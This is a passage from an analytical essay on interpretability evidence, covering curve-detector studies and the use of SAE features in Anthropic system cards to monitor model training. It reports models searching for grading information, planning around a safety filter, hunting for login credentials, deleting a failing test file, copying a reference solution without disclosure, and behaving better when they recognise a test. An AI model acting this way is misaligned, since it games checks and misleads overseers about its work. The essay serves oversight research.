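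The other 45% seems to count against the claim. Cammarata and colleagues attribute it to labeling errors and to noisy images that activate the neuron by mistake. After labeling hundreds of curves, Cammarata had begun to see afterimages and couldn't tell faint curves from illusions, and the synthesized images of contributions showed subtle curves in many pictures he had labeled as having none. The team suggests that the neuron may be better than people at finding curves. That may well be true, but if every disagreement between the person and the neuron counts as the person's mistake, the labeling can no longer refute the claim.

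The drawings made for the study were a better test. The team drew curves that varied in orientation and curvature, and some activated neurons up to 24 standard deviations above the average for the dataset. They then drew sharp angles and shapes between angles and curves. The response grew as the shapes became rounder, so the neurons were not simply responding to any two lines at the right orientation. Tiny changes in orientation or curvature sometimes changed the activation dramatically, a weakness that photographs had not revealed.

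In *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), much the same team later worked out from the weights how earlier layers combine into curve detectors, then built a network by hand on the same principles. The hand-built neurons responded to drawn curves much as the trained ones did, across a range of sizes and orientations. This is strong evidence that the team had understood how the network detects curves. The published comparison used only curves, so it provides no evidence about whether the trained neurons also respond to something else.

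Defenders of trained judgment can point out that the team "understood the basics of curves at our first glance", and that months of tests did not change the main label. Skeptics can reply that the team picked curves partly because they are easy to draw, so a good first guess here is weak evidence about guesses at features for deception. Judgment was also less decisive in the next layer. One neuron there seemed to detect curves, with odd responses at two other angles, until photographs showed that it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen from the side. Cammarata and colleagues admit that whether to call such a neuron a detector of curves or of objects is a judgment call.

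The tests are the main evidence for anyone outside the team, because a skeptic can feed the same drawings to the same network without trusting anyone's interpretation of the images. Experts also had no clear advantage over lay people in the prediction experiments. Judgment was still essential for deciding what to draw.

The study still doesn't support every claim in the table. Most of the images that Cammarata labeled as curves activated the neuron weakly or not at all. The team attributes this partly to labeling error and the rarity of clear curves, so it did not publish figures on how many curves the neuron misses. The ten neurons also left gaps in the range of orientations. Gorton later applied SAEs to the early layers of the same network and found that at least some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help represent interpretable features. Studying a layer one neuron at a time can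 therefore miss features, even in a well-studied network.

### Features in two system cards

Laboratories now cite internal features when they assess their own models. A system card describes a model and the tests its developer ran on it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) already covered attempts to suppress the model's internal representations of being evaluated. Anthropic used SAE features, among other tools, to investigate the behavior of Claude Opus 4.6. Its system cards for two 2026 models go into more detail.

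In the April card, for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes an SAE trained on one layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic listed concepts, including deception, unsafe behavior and awareness of being evaluated, then used automatically written pairs of texts that differed in the concept to identify the matching features. It presents the features with their top examples and the output words they most promote. The pairs are better evidence than top examples alone, because a feature has to respond differently to two similar texts. Anthropic also added features that staff noticed while reading particular transcripts, which is closer to exploration.

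Anthropic then used the features to monitor training, flagging a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. Another Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and Anthropic removed groups in which, for example, the model was only reading about deception or writing fiction about it. Staff reviewed the most worrying remaining groups. In one transcript, flagged because of a feature labeled "strategic manipulation", the model searched the file system for information about how its task would be scored.

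Anyone can read the commands in such a transcript without relying on the label, but conclusions about what the model represented while issuing them depend on it. In one case, a safety filter blocked a dangerous setting and the model planned a way around it. Features labeled as secrecy and policy violation were active. A second tool, which turns activations into short English descriptions, suggested that the model treated its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check rather than a belief that doing so was wrong. With only the labels, a reader could easily have taken the features as evidence of guilt.

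The most informative check involved a feature labeled "unsafe and risky code", which was active while the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials. When Anthropic added the feature's direction to the model's activations, the model searched less because it more often declared the task unsafe and refused. Subtracting the direction also reduced the searching, but the model then did the task by ordinary means. The label roughly describes when the feature is active but is misleading about what it does, since one might expect adding the direction to increase the searching.

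Anthropic's explanation is that the feature carries both the idea of the risky act and a sense that it is bad, and that the bad connotation has the stronger effect when the feature is very active. Consistent with this, Anthropic reports that in some other settings a moderate increase in the feature made misbehavior more common and a larger one reduced it. The ten emotion directions most similar to the feature are also all negative, though even the top three have a similarity of only 0.13, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Since Anthropic arrived at the explanation after seeing the results, a new prediction about another feature would test it better.

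Anthropic interpreted missing features in two different ways. In one episode, the model ran a database search that was too broad and came across an answer it was not allowed to see. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the search was an accident. In another, the model deleted a test file that its changes had broken. The English descriptions mentioned a grader on about 10% of the tokens, but Anthropic found no SAE feature for awareness of grading and suspected that its SAE was too small to have learned one. Both readings are plausible, and the English descriptions support the second. But if the SAE can miss awareness of grading, it might also have missed an intention to look up the answer.

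In its *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, Anthropic reports that it again failed to measure awareness of grading with SAEs. It suggests that its SAEs may lack the relevant features or that its method of interpreting features may be inadequate. It relied mainly on the English descriptions instead, and warns that they can contain invented details.

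To corroborate the descriptions, Anthropic compared them with directions derived from contrasting prompts, such as one about writing code and another about writing code that will be graded. The two methods broadly agreed about which training tasks involved awareness of grading. Anthropic then suppressed these directions and, as a control, a direction derived from two sentences about a train arriving and leaving. Suppressing awareness of grading lowered the model's reward and reduced habits such as announcing that it had followed instructions. This is good evidence that the directions affect how the model presents its work, but it doesn't show whether awareness of grading makes the model more likely to cheat. Anthropic acknowledges this and describes the missing experiment, which would strengthen the directions and look for more cheating. It ran these analyses on a version of the model that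 differs from the final one in important ways.

The June card's summary makes a stronger claim than its methods section. In the summary, Anthropic writes that its analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" when it acts recklessly. In the methods section, it cautions that the descriptions, taken alone, show only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about that concept. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises the candor of that earlier model's card but similarly finds some verdicts stronger than the methods warrant, partly because many of the evaluators come from the same model family and may share its assumptions. This objection also applies to using Claude to sort alarms from Claude.

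Internal features are only part of Anthropic's case for these models. It also cites realistic data from internal use and its experience with similar models after release as reasons it remains fairly confident in its tests of Mythos 5. An error in one feature's label would therefore weaken the case but not refute it.

### What each kind of mistake costs

The argument for a stricter standard in safety work starts from the cost of false reassurance. Let q be the probability that a model has a serious flaw, L the harm if the developer releases it with the flaw, and K the cost of an investigation that would find the flaw. Investigating is worthwhile when

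q > K/L

If the harm from a flaw would be 1,000 times the cost of investigating, even a 0.2% chance of the flaw justifies an investigation. Even quite poor evidence can raise the probability that far, so a feature with a doubtful label may be enough to start one.

The same ratio means that reassurance needs strong evidence. Investigators should keep searching until the probability of a flaw is below 0.1%. If it starts at 10%, a single search that finds nothing is enough only if the search detects about 99.1% of such flaws. Nobody has shown that top examples, visualizations or SAE features come close to that rate for deception. So the claim that "the deception feature was never active" needs much more support than the claim that "the deception feature was active here", even if both concern the same feature.

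However, false alarms can do harm, and monitoring for rare behavior produces many of them. Suppose that 1 transcript in 10,000 contains real deception and that a feature never misses it. An alarm set for the top 1% will flag about 100 of those 10,000 transcripts, and all but one will be false alarms. Staff who read 99 harmless transcripts for every real case may stop paying attention, and a filter meant to remove the harmless ones can also remove the real one. A wrong label can also lead a developer to fix the wrong thing. In the April card, a feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active when the model emptied some files because it had no tool for deleting them. Anthropic worried that rewarding an act the model represents as wrong might encourage other misbehavior. If the feature tracks something more like awkwardness, there is less reason for that worry.

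Still, the same alarm drew attention to an episode in which a bug had left out the deletion tool, which was worth knowing whatever the feature represents. In the June card, a direction labeled "feeling bored" flagged a transcript in which the model copied a reference solution without saying so in its report. A rule that admitted only fully validated labels would have excluded both leads.

A standard that no method can meet would also leave reviewers with only behavioral tests, and a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Internal evidence can help with this problem. In Anthropic's behavioral tests of Mythos Preview, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs of test awareness, mostly unspoken, compared with about 0.3% of turns in ordinary coding work. When Anthropic suppressed the directions for this awareness in an early version of the model, misbehavior rose moderately but stayed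 below the rates for two earlier Claude models without suppression. The result is useful even though the directions are imperfect, because it estimates how much ordinary test scores might overstate how well the model behaves. Anthropic also used random directions as a control, which made the result more convincing.

Strict standards should apply only when somebody wants to stop looking for problems. This is the best answer to the objection that they would discard useful leads. Top examples and any kind of visualization are good enough for finding leads, provided that researchers can check the underlying behavior directly. To support a claim of safety, a developer would need to publish samples from across a feature's range, its miss rate on verified cases, and the effects of strengthening and suppressing it. The miss rate is the hardest of these to get. Researchers can plant deception in a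 model and count how often a feature detects it, but planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and nobody has a large collection of natural deception with labels known to be correct.
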